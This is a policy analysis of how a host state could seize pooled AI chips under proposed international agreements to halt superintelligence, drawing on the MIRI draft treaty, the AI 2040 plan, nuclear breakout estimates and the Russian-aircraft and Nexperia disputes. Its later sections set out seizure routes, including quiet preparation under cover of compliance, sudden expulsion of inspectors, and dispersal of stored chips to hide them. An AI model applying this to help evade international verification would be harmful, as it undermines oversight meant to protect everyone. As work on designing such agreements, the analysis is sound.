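# Seizure of pooled AI compute by the state that hosts it

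## Why pooling AI chips creates a seizure problem

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would have states gather their AI chips into a limited number of declared data centres, where inspectors could monitor how the chips are used. Consolidation need not change who owns the chips. A pooled facility is a data centre or store that holds consolidated chips under international monitoring. It stands on some state's territory, within reach of that state's police and soldiers, while the inspectors can only observe and report. A seizure occurs when the host government takes physical control of the facility in violation of the agreement.

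The agreements are meant to stop or delay AI systems that their proponents think are too dangerous to build yet, above all superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement to build the capability it forbids, and seizing pooled chips is one way to start. How much a seizure matters depends on the breakout time and the response window. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out until the forbidden capability exists. The response window is the time other states have, once a breakout starts, to detect it, decide what to do and act before it succeeds.

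### What AI chips do and how analysts count them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time as the model processes data, and inference is the use of the finished model. Both require enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time, and AI chips are processors that specialise in this. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a dataset from a research group that tracks the industry, covers more than 180 types, including Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units.

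A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives figures of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second in training under favourable conditions. A single H100 would therefore need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than a century to train either model.

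Developers get round this by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which then have to work together. In a common arrangement, each chip takes a different slice of the data and computes how the weights should change. The chips have to combine these changes before any can start on its next slice, and a run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. The largest models also do not fit in one chip's memory, so the chips in a group each hold part of the model and pass intermediate results back and forth. Slow links leave expensive chips idle. A training cluster is in effect one large machine, which needs its own network, power supply and cooling as well as chips.

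Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) put the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and found that it had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an earlier Epoch AI count of more than 15 million, with a power demand above 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's. The unit is crude because it compares arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that takes both into account.

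The bulk of this hardware makes it an attractive target for arms control. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI argues that developers need large-scale compute (computing power), because the amount used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It adds that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

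Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would make even a repeat of DeepSeek-R1 illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms have historically cut the FLOP needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year.

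The rule on chips follows from the limits on training. The draft would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, according to notes published with a version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. Training runs of the prohibited size would therefore be impractical for anyone who stays within the chip limit.

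Much of the hardware would not move. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as the domestic government and the treaty's inspectorate supervised them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Chips are easier to find when more of them are at one site. According to the notes, a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw, and intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000. It is unclear whether they can locate sites of 1,000, and finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult. One option is to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty, though a slower schedule gives states more chances to hide chips.

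Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because current chips have only limited built-in security features. They would check that the chips are either off or doing only permitted work, such as running old models. Chips that are off can be switched on again, which the draft deliberately allows in order to preserve the safe uses of existing AI.

### Plan A

The other full proposal, *AI 2040* by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, is a story about how governments ought to handle superintelligence. The AI Futures Project released it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its central policy is called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and hold off superintelligence until 2040. AI development continues in the meantime, slowly and with all research in the open, while the two powers accept "mutually assured compute destruction",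 a threat against data centres that works like nuclear deterrence.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is manageable because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. The governments also search for existing chips. They can find giant data centres by their size and electricity use, and most of the remaining chips through the customer records of Nvidia and of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The chips then go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", and each side's auditors inspect the other side's sites. Alexander reports the project's estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. The technology for monitoring what the chips compute would not be ready for another one to two years.

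Other countries would join Plan A later as observers with little real say. In exchange for following the rules, they would receive benefits including data centres on their own territory. This would create some new hosts, though Alexander describes this part as a nice gesture that the deal doesn't need.

A state that seized a facility would gain quite different things under the two plans. Under the MIRI draft, a facility holds old models and idle or restricted chips. Under Plan A, by the mid-2030s, the whitesites run models about as capable as the most gifted humans, alongside the hardware for training better ones.

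### Covert cheating and open seizure

Most of the verification in both plans addresses covert cheating, in which a state keeps chips undeclared or secretly misuses declared ones. The cheating has to stay hidden for as long as it continues, which keeps it small. Alexander reports the project's calculation that a state which hid the missing 1.5% of compute and devoted it to the most dangerous military AI it could train would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

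A host state can seize pooled chips openly. If it expels the inspectors, everybody learns of it within hours, but the chips are still in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes physical inspections in which international inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, primarily to ensure that declared chips do not leave. The host can seize the chips without moving them, because they are already in a working cluster with a power supply.

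Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". They rely on nonproliferation and enforcement for those. Nonproliferation mostly means export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at states outside the agreement, and it does little to restrain a party that already hosts a million chips. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the offender's AI project by other means. One advantage of centralised chips, according to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, is that other parties could destroy them more easily.

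Whether enforcement would come in time depends on the length of the response window. Sanctions commonly take months or years to hurt, but a state that seized a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the legal training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, on the assumptions behind the 16-chip rule. Three hours is not an estimate of breakout time, because Scher and colleagues set the limit low out of caution, and crossing it would not by itself produce a dangerous system.

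The MIRI paper raises a version of this objection to its own proposal. It warns that if AI chips remain, a country that decided to flout the agreement might build superintelligence quickly and leave others little time to stop it. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might make building it take a decade or more. The paper nevertheless keeps the chips, and expresses optimism that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop rogue states. That hope is reasonable if the rogue state is a minor power, but much less so if it is one of the two governments that are supposed to supply the political will.

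If Plan A's estimate of 98.5% is right, the known sites hold about 65 times as much compute as the hidden remainder, and the reassuring figure of more than a decade applies only to the remainder. Under both plans, large data centres that stay where they are were already within their governments' reach before any agreement. Consolidation keeps them within reach and adds the chips that used to be scattered in small clusters.

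The danger also exists when the host joins in good faith, because agreements can break down. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. Friedman's critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the Plan A authors' own analysis as giving roughly a 48% chance that their deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A host that keeps running its data centres after a collapse may not be breaking any rule.

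### Where the chips are

The MIRI draft lets large data centres stay where they are, and Plan A has the Americans and the Chinese audit sites in each other's countries. Neither plan would send most of the world's chips to a neutral custodian, so where chips are now is a fair guide to which states could seize them.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate dates from October 2026 and is based on customs records. Applied to Stanford's world total, these shares give about 12 million H100-equivalents in the United States, 1.7 million in China and 3 million everywhere else. The absolute numbers go out of date quickly because new capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped tensor processing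 units equivalent to 2 million H100s.

China's share is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI's count of computing clusters in May 2025 gave China 15% and the United States about three-quarters, but it used a different method, so the lower recent figure doesn't necessarily mean that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems in an opaque industry. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. Even if China's true share were double the customs-based estimate, the United States would still have more than three times as much compute.

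Individual sites differ in capacity as sharply as the totals do. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so an American government that seized Colossus 2 would gain about 14 times as much compute as Horinger has.

Whether a state can seize AI chips depends on where they are rather than who owns them. A host can take foreign-owned machines on its own soil, but it cannot send police to collect its own companies' machines in another country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but some of their data centres are abroad.

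The main potential seizers are therefore the strongest parties to the agreement, far ahead of small custodian states. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, so that decision-making reflects where power lies. They would also host most of the pooled compute and lead any enforcement. If China seized the facilities on its territory, the United States could respond with about seven times as much compute and the backing of a coalition. If the United States seized the facilities on its own territory, the coalition would immediately lose its strongest enforcer, and China, the next strongest, would have only about a seventh as much compute as the United States.

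## What a host state must do to seize a facility and use it

A host state's police or soldiers can take over a data centre in a few hours. To train a forbidden AI system there, the state must also keep the machines powered and cooled, find people to run them, gain administrative control, and supply models, data and researchers. No government is known to have done all this with a large AI cluster, so the times below are rough estimates, and the best evidence comes from disputes over other complex machines.

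### From the order to a working cluster

A seizure starts with a decree, an emergency law or a military command. A united government can issue one within days. McGuireWoods, a law firm that acted for one of the companies whose aircraft Russia kept in 2022, dates the first government restraint on the planes to 5 March, nine days after the invasion of Ukraine. A seizure order can fail if courts, ministers or officers refuse to carry it out. It can also leak, which gives the owner time to shut the site down.

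Removing the inspectors takes hours or days, because they have no means of resisting. North Korea ordered the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors out on 27 December 2002, and they left four days later. Other states will learn from the expulsion that a breakout has started, if they did not know already. Foreign engineers are harder to deal with, because the host loses their knowledge of the site if they leave. Detaining them would add a hostage crisis to the breach, and they would probably do poor work.

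The host state usually controls the grid, so it can keep power and cooling on in a data centre that is still running when the police arrive. After an abrupt shutdown, engineers have to restart thousands of machines and replace the parts that fail, which could take days or weeks. The host will eventually need spare pumps, transformers and network equipment, some of it from abroad.

Even an intact cluster needs constant attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A host state can order its own citizens back to work, or pay them well, and most would probably return within days. But if a foreign company ran the cluster mainly from its headquarters, the local staff may know how to replace a broken server but not how to keep a large training run going. Finding and training people who can do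 that could take months.

The seizer also needs administrative control, meaning the accounts and permissions that determine which programs run on the machines. A domestic owner can hand these over the same day, willingly or under legal compulsion, but a foreign owner can refuse. The seizer might then have to rebuild much of the cluster's software, which could take weeks or months, and it might lose the data stored at the site. Coded locks that stop chips from working without outside permission could add to the delay or make the cluster useless.

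Finally, the host needs a training programme. Some hosts will already have capable models, and others may find them at the site, especially under Plan A. A government can collect training data in advance. Experienced researchers are scarcer. The United States and China could turn to their leading laboratories, though some staff would refuse. Most other states would have to recruit from a small international pool.

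| Step | What can fail | Host with its own operators and AI laboratories | Host that relies on foreign ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or military act | Officials refuse; the plan leaks | Hours to days | Hours to days |
| Removing inspectors and foreign staff | Early alarm; lost expertise | Hours to days | Days |
| Power and cooling | Abrupt shutdown; missing parts | No gap, or days to weeks after a shutdown | The same, with more trouble over parts |
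| Operators | Refusal; too few skilled people | Days | Weeks to months |
| Administrative control | The owner withholds access; coded locks | Hours to days | Weeks to months, possibly never |
| Models, data and researchers | Researchers refuse or emigrate | Days to weeks | Months to years |

The steps overlap, and a government can prepare for most of them before it acts. A host in the stronger position might have a working cluster within one or two weeks, or much sooner if it had prepared well. A host that relied on foreigners would probably need several months.

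### Russia's foreign-leased aircraft

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying hundreds of aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. The lessors ended the leases and demanded the planes back. Russian authorities detained more than 400 aircraft, according to Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that represented three of the lessors. An export ban took effect on 10 March 2022 and was later extended to the end of 2025, as Aviation News Online reports. Russia also moved hundreds of the jets to its own aircraft register, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025).

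The Russian government only had to ban the planes from leaving, because Russian pilots and mechanics already operated them and many were at Russian airports. The American and Chinese governments would be in much the same position with data centres that their own companies run at home.

Keeping the aircraft in service was harder, because Western sanctions cut the airlines off from Airbus and Boeing. The airlines took parts from some planes to repair others, did more maintenance in Russia and bought components through intermediaries in third countries. Most of the fleet was still flying four years later. In June 2026 the newspaper Kommersant counted 130 of 673 aircraft out of service at the 11 airlines that carry more than 90% of Russia's passengers, according to HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026).

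The share of planes grounded varies widely between airlines. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) puts it at nearly 30% for the major airlines outside the state-controlled Aeroflot Group, and at about 32% for S7, the largest private carrier, mostly because of engine problems in its Airbus jets. By October, Russia had asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance, and the share of planes on the ground was double the normal rate, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). These figures cover whole fleets, including planes that Russia did not seize, so they are only a rough guide to the condition of the seized ones.

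Without its makers' support, the fleet thus deteriorated over years, and an AI cluster would probably deteriorate faster. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary, write that AI chips need replacing after three to five years. They consider the threat to cut off future export licences the strongest tool the United States has for making foreign buyers comply. The threat is serious for a host that wants a lasting AI industry, but much less so for one that needs the chips for only a few months.

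The courts were slower still. Lessors brought six actions in London against their insurers over 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion, according to the High Court's summary of its judgment, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). Some policies covered war risks and others covered most other causes of loss, so the insurers disputed whether the airlines had kept the planes for commercial reasons or because of a government order. They also argued that aircraft Russian airlines were still operating could not count as lost, as Insurance Business' *Lloyd's, AIG, Chubb, Swiss Re hit by Russian jet decision* reports.

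In June 2025 Mr Justice Butcher rejected that argument. He held that the owners had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect, and that the war-risk insurers had to pay. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, won just over $1 billion, about half of what it had sought, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026). On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave three insurers permission to challenge the ruling, including on whether there had been a "total loss", according to the barristers' chambers 7KBW. Further claims, under the Russian airlines' own policies, were due for trial in late 2026, according to the law firm Stewarts.

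The owners sued for insurance money, not for the planes, and still waited more than three years for a judgment. A similar lawsuit over seized chips would probably end long after the breakout had succeeded or failed.

### Nexperia

In the Nexperia dispute, the Dutch government had legal authority over a company but no power over the foreign factory that the company depended on. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic chips that cars need for headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, for the first time since 1952. The Dutch government (2025) said it feared the chief executive was improperly transferring money and technology to a foreign entity. The order allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued, according to the Dutch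 government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

Nexperia board members separately asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to intervene. The court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to a trustee, so Wingtech lost control of Nexperia under Dutch law.

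Nexperia said that Beijing had banned it from exporting certain goods from China since 4 October, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. Two weeks later, the Chinese unit told its employees to follow only domestic managers and reject instructions from abroad, according to Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). On 29 October, the Dutch side told customers that it was stopping direct shipments of wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, to its Chinese assembly plant, which it said had refused to pay for them.

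Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025) reports that the plant had handled about half of Nexperia's volume. The head of the Chinese unit says it handled 70% of shipments. Carmakers rushed to find other suppliers (ClickOrlando, 2026). The minister suspended the order on 19 November after talks with the Chinese authorities, but the court's measures stayed in force.

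Each side now held half of a production line. The Chinese unit began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and by September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain and resumed work at the plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch side has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

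The legal dispute is still open. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept Zhang's suspension in place (Nexperia, *Update on company developments*, 2026). The court also found that the split had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto. Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants over what it calls a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

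On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. It also confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for new investors. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), those officials acknowledge that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, which are effectively separate from the rest of the group. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

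More than a year of Dutch orders and rulings has not returned the Chinese plant to Dutch control. The side that held the plant was also hurt, because it needed most of a year to replace its supply of wafers. A seized data centre would be less vulnerable to a break in supply, because its chips are already installed and it can run for months on electricity, maintenance and a stock of spare parts.

### Who runs the world's data centres

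At Nexperia's Chinese plant, the local managers sided with Wingtech. How easily a host could take over a data centre also depends on who operates it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common. The operators were much less evenly spread once the projects were weighted by investment, a proxy for computing capacity.

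| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 48% | 56% |
| Domestic company (outside the US and China) | 11% | 19% |
| Chinese company | 5% | Close to 0% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

The figures are approximate because the operator is unknown for over a third of the investment, and the reviewers say the figures probably underestimate what Chinese companies run. Still, a typical host outside the United States and China would have to take over from an American operator. In the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security, the Emirati company G42 would reportedly receive only a fifth of the 500,000 chips allowed each year, and American companies operating there would receive the rest.

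Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, counting both sites at home and American-run sites abroad. They caution that control also depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation. If a host state seized an American-run site, Washington could order the operator to withdraw its engineers and withhold administrative access. That could delay the host by months, but it would not get the chips back.

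Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered the same danger in May 2025, when the United States was negotiating large chip sales to the Gulf states. They accept that a state could pool the chips on its territory to build one massive model, but argue that "nationalizing and aggregating existing data centers would not be straightforward" and that dividing the chips among several companies reduces the risk. If a few companies do receive large shipments, they would prefer these companies to be joint ventures with American firms or subsidiaries of the big American ones. They also say that many of these countries lack the talent to train competitive models even with enough chips.

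The commentary does not spell out the obstacles, but they would include dealing with several owners at once, each with its own staff and administrative systems, and linking clusters that were not designed to work together. Moving small clusters into one large facility removes part of this protection, because it does some of the aggregating in advance. The argument is also weak for a single site with hundreds of thousands of chips in one cluster, and for the United States and China, which have both the operators and the talent.

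### Four routes to a seizure

A host can announce that it is leaving the agreement, take over the facility once its membership ends, and claim that it is breaking no rule. Treaties often require notice of withdrawal, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. Notice gives other states a clear warning, but the host can use that time to recruit operators, collect data and prepare its laboratories.

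Nationalisation is more ambiguous. A government can take a facility from its owner, leave the inspectors in place and describe the change as a matter of economic security. The Dutch government presented its order on Nexperia as a response to problems at one company, and said that production could continue. If an agreement does not regulate who owns the chips, other states may struggle to agree that a change of owner is a breach. The host also gains legal authority over the staff and the administrative accounts, so it will need much less time to start using the facility if it later expels the inspectors.

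Some hosts might appear to comply for years while they prepare. They could appoint loyal managers, replace foreign engineers with their own citizens and find technical reasons to restrict inspections, while diverting small amounts of compute to forbidden work. Each move risks exposure, but when the host finally expels the inspectors, nearly everything else it needs is in place. Breakout time, counted from the decision to seize the facility, may be long on this route, but most of it passes before other states have clear evidence to act on.

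Coup plotters or an invading army may also seize the facility. They would usually start from a worse position than a government, since operators may flee or refuse to work, and the lawful government would have a strong reason to help outsiders disable the site. An invader with a strong AI industry could bring its own engineers, but would have to run a fragile cluster in a war zone. A coup that succeeds quickly is more dangerous, because the new rulers would take over the state's police, grid and laboratories, and may feel no obligation to honour an agreement their predecessors signed.

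The most effective plan for a state with its own operators and laboratories is probably to prepare quietly, under cover of compliance or a nationalisation, and then carry out a sudden expulsion. An agreement that treats the expulsion as the start of the breakout would leave other states very little time to respond.

### Running data centres and chips in storage

A running data centre is the most useful thing to seize, because the cluster already works. If the chips are installed but switched off, the host has to restart and test them, which might take days or weeks. If the chips are in cold storage, the host needs a building with enough power and cooling, network equipment, and people to assemble the cluster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a cluster with 100,000 H100s, which the industry considered extraordinarily fast. A host with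 an empty data centre ready could do it sooner, and one that had to build from nothing would probably need a year or more. Removing essential parts from the chips' servers before storage would lengthen the delay.

However, stored chips are easier for the host to hide. A host cannot easily move a running cluster without taking it apart, so other states know where the seized chips are. It can send stored chips by lorry, on the night of the seizure, to several smaller sites that intelligence services may struggle to find. Other states would then have months before the chips were back in use, but might not know where they were.

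## How fast seized chips could produce a forbidden AI system

A host state with a working cluster still needs time to build the forbidden AI system. This period is called breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. The method nuclear analysts use to estimate it also works fairly well for chips, though most of its weaknesses remain.

### Breakout time in nuclear arms control

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The best-known estimates concern Iran and uranium. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Raising that concentration is called enrichment, and Iran did it with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high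 speed.

The usual measure of the material needed for one bomb is the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity", 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Weapons-grade uranium also contains small amounts of other isotopes, so the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* gives the amount as about 27 kilograms of uranium. Experienced nuclear states have built warheads with less. Iran had never built one and would probably have needed at least that much, because manufacturing wastes some material.

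Analysts estimate breakout time by dividing the remaining enrichment work by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. The rate depends on the number, type and efficiency of the centrifuges. The remaining work depends heavily on the country's existing stockpile, because enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran had more than 10,000 first-generation centrifuges and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for a bomb if enriched further. Analysts put its breakout time at two to three months.

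The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers restricted Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years, and to holding at most 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years. The Obama administration estimated that these limits extended breakout time to about 12 months. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, had promised "a minimum of a year", according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). The 12-month figure does not appear in the deal, as Iran International's *US Officials* notes, but politicians came to judge the deal by it. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* describes breakout time as one of the most important criteria for the deal.

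The gain was easy to reverse. The deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges at its own nuclear sites instead of destroying them or shipping them abroad. JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank, criticises this concession because it would help Iran rebuild quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft similarly lets states keep AI chips that are switched off. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. By June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months.

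Breakout time in this sense ends when the country has the uranium, before it has a weapon. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape the bomb's core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. Former American officials have said this could take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a bomb. A single untested bomb would also be a poor deterrent, and more bombs would need more uranium.

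The estimates also don't measure intent. Iran's breakout time fell by at least half between 2019 and 2020, yet the US State Department reported in 2020 that Iran was not doing the work needed to design a weapon. The estimates don't cover secret sites either. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran wanted a bomb, it would more likely use undeclared facilities, a route called "sneak-out" in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an older inspection system designed around declared sites had repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes behind them all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb.

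The nuclear breakout calculation suits an open seizure of pooled chips well, because the seizure is a breakout from declared sites. Other states know roughly how many chips the host has taken, just as inspectors knew how many centrifuges Iran was running.

### The training-time formula

For AI, the remaining work is the number of FLOP in a training run, and chips take the place of centrifuges:

T = F / (N × p × u)

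T is the training time in seconds, F is the size of the training run in FLOP, and N is the number of chips. p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. u is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice. It is below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers common in older training runs but roughly twice as fast to process. At 50% utilisation, each chip contributes about 10^15 FLOP a second. The notes on the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It use these values and call them realistic but optimistic.

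| Size of run | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | About 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | Under 3 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 200 years | About 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 2,000 years | Almost 4 months |

The notes give the times of 7 days and 2 years for 16 chips. The other times, including all those for 100,000 chips, were calculated for this report with the same formula. The very short and very long times only illustrate the scale; for example, no one would start up a giant cluster for two minutes of work.

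In the formula, doubling the number of chips halves the time. Real clusters gain somewhat less, because more chips have to exchange data. The formula also assumes a single cluster, so a host that seizes ten separate sites cannot simply add up their chips.

Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took longer than the formula predicts. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 31 million chip-hours, which is about 78 days on 16,384 H100s, while the formula gives 27 days. The difference is mostly because Meta trained with 16-bit numbers and achieved lower utilisation. At the speed Meta reached, 100,000 H100s would need about 34 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Twelve days is therefore close to the best case for a skilled team, and a month or more is a safer guess for a host that has just taken over an unfamiliar cluster.

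### How large the forbidden run would have to be

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Until recently, that much compute looked modest for a leading model. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

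With Anthropic's methods and data, a host that held 100,000 H100s could therefore repeat the training of most of these models in two to five weeks. The total covers the later stages of training as well as the initial one, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

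The strongest models probably needed more. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's "most" leaves room for larger runs, and considers a case where Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic used about 10^27 FLOP for its Mythos model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also took nearly 10^27, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. On 100,000 H100s, such a run would take about four months in the best case and close to a year at Meta's speed. With a million chips in one cluster, the best case would again be 12 days.

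All of these runs would be illegal under the draft, but none of them produced superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so F is by far the most uncertain number in the formula. Analysts can estimate the number of chips at a seized site to within a factor of about two, and the site's utilisation more closely, but their guesses about the size of a dangerous run could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

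Limits on the size of training runs have the same problem. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some highly capable models, and that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass 10^25 in a little over a day.

### Experiments, data and better algorithms

The formula covers one successful run, but a laboratory usually does a lot of other computing first. Researchers test designs at small scale, test mixtures of data and abandon runs that go wrong. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative rather than measured breakdown in which an AI company spends 64% of its compute on research and development to improve capabilities and 19% on serving customers. The final training run is only one item within the 64%.

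The amount of this extra work depends on the host's aim. If the host wants to reproduce a model its laboratories already know how to train, it can skip most of the experiments. Building a system more capable than any before it would take many more experiments, which would compete with the final run for the same chips. A host with that aim should expect to use several times the compute of the final run.

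Text collected in advance is only part of the data a host needs. Newer training methods also rely on large sets of practice tasks with checkable answers, and skilled people need time to build and test these tasks. Experienced researchers also save compute, because they can tell from early signs that a run is failing and stop it before it wastes weeks.

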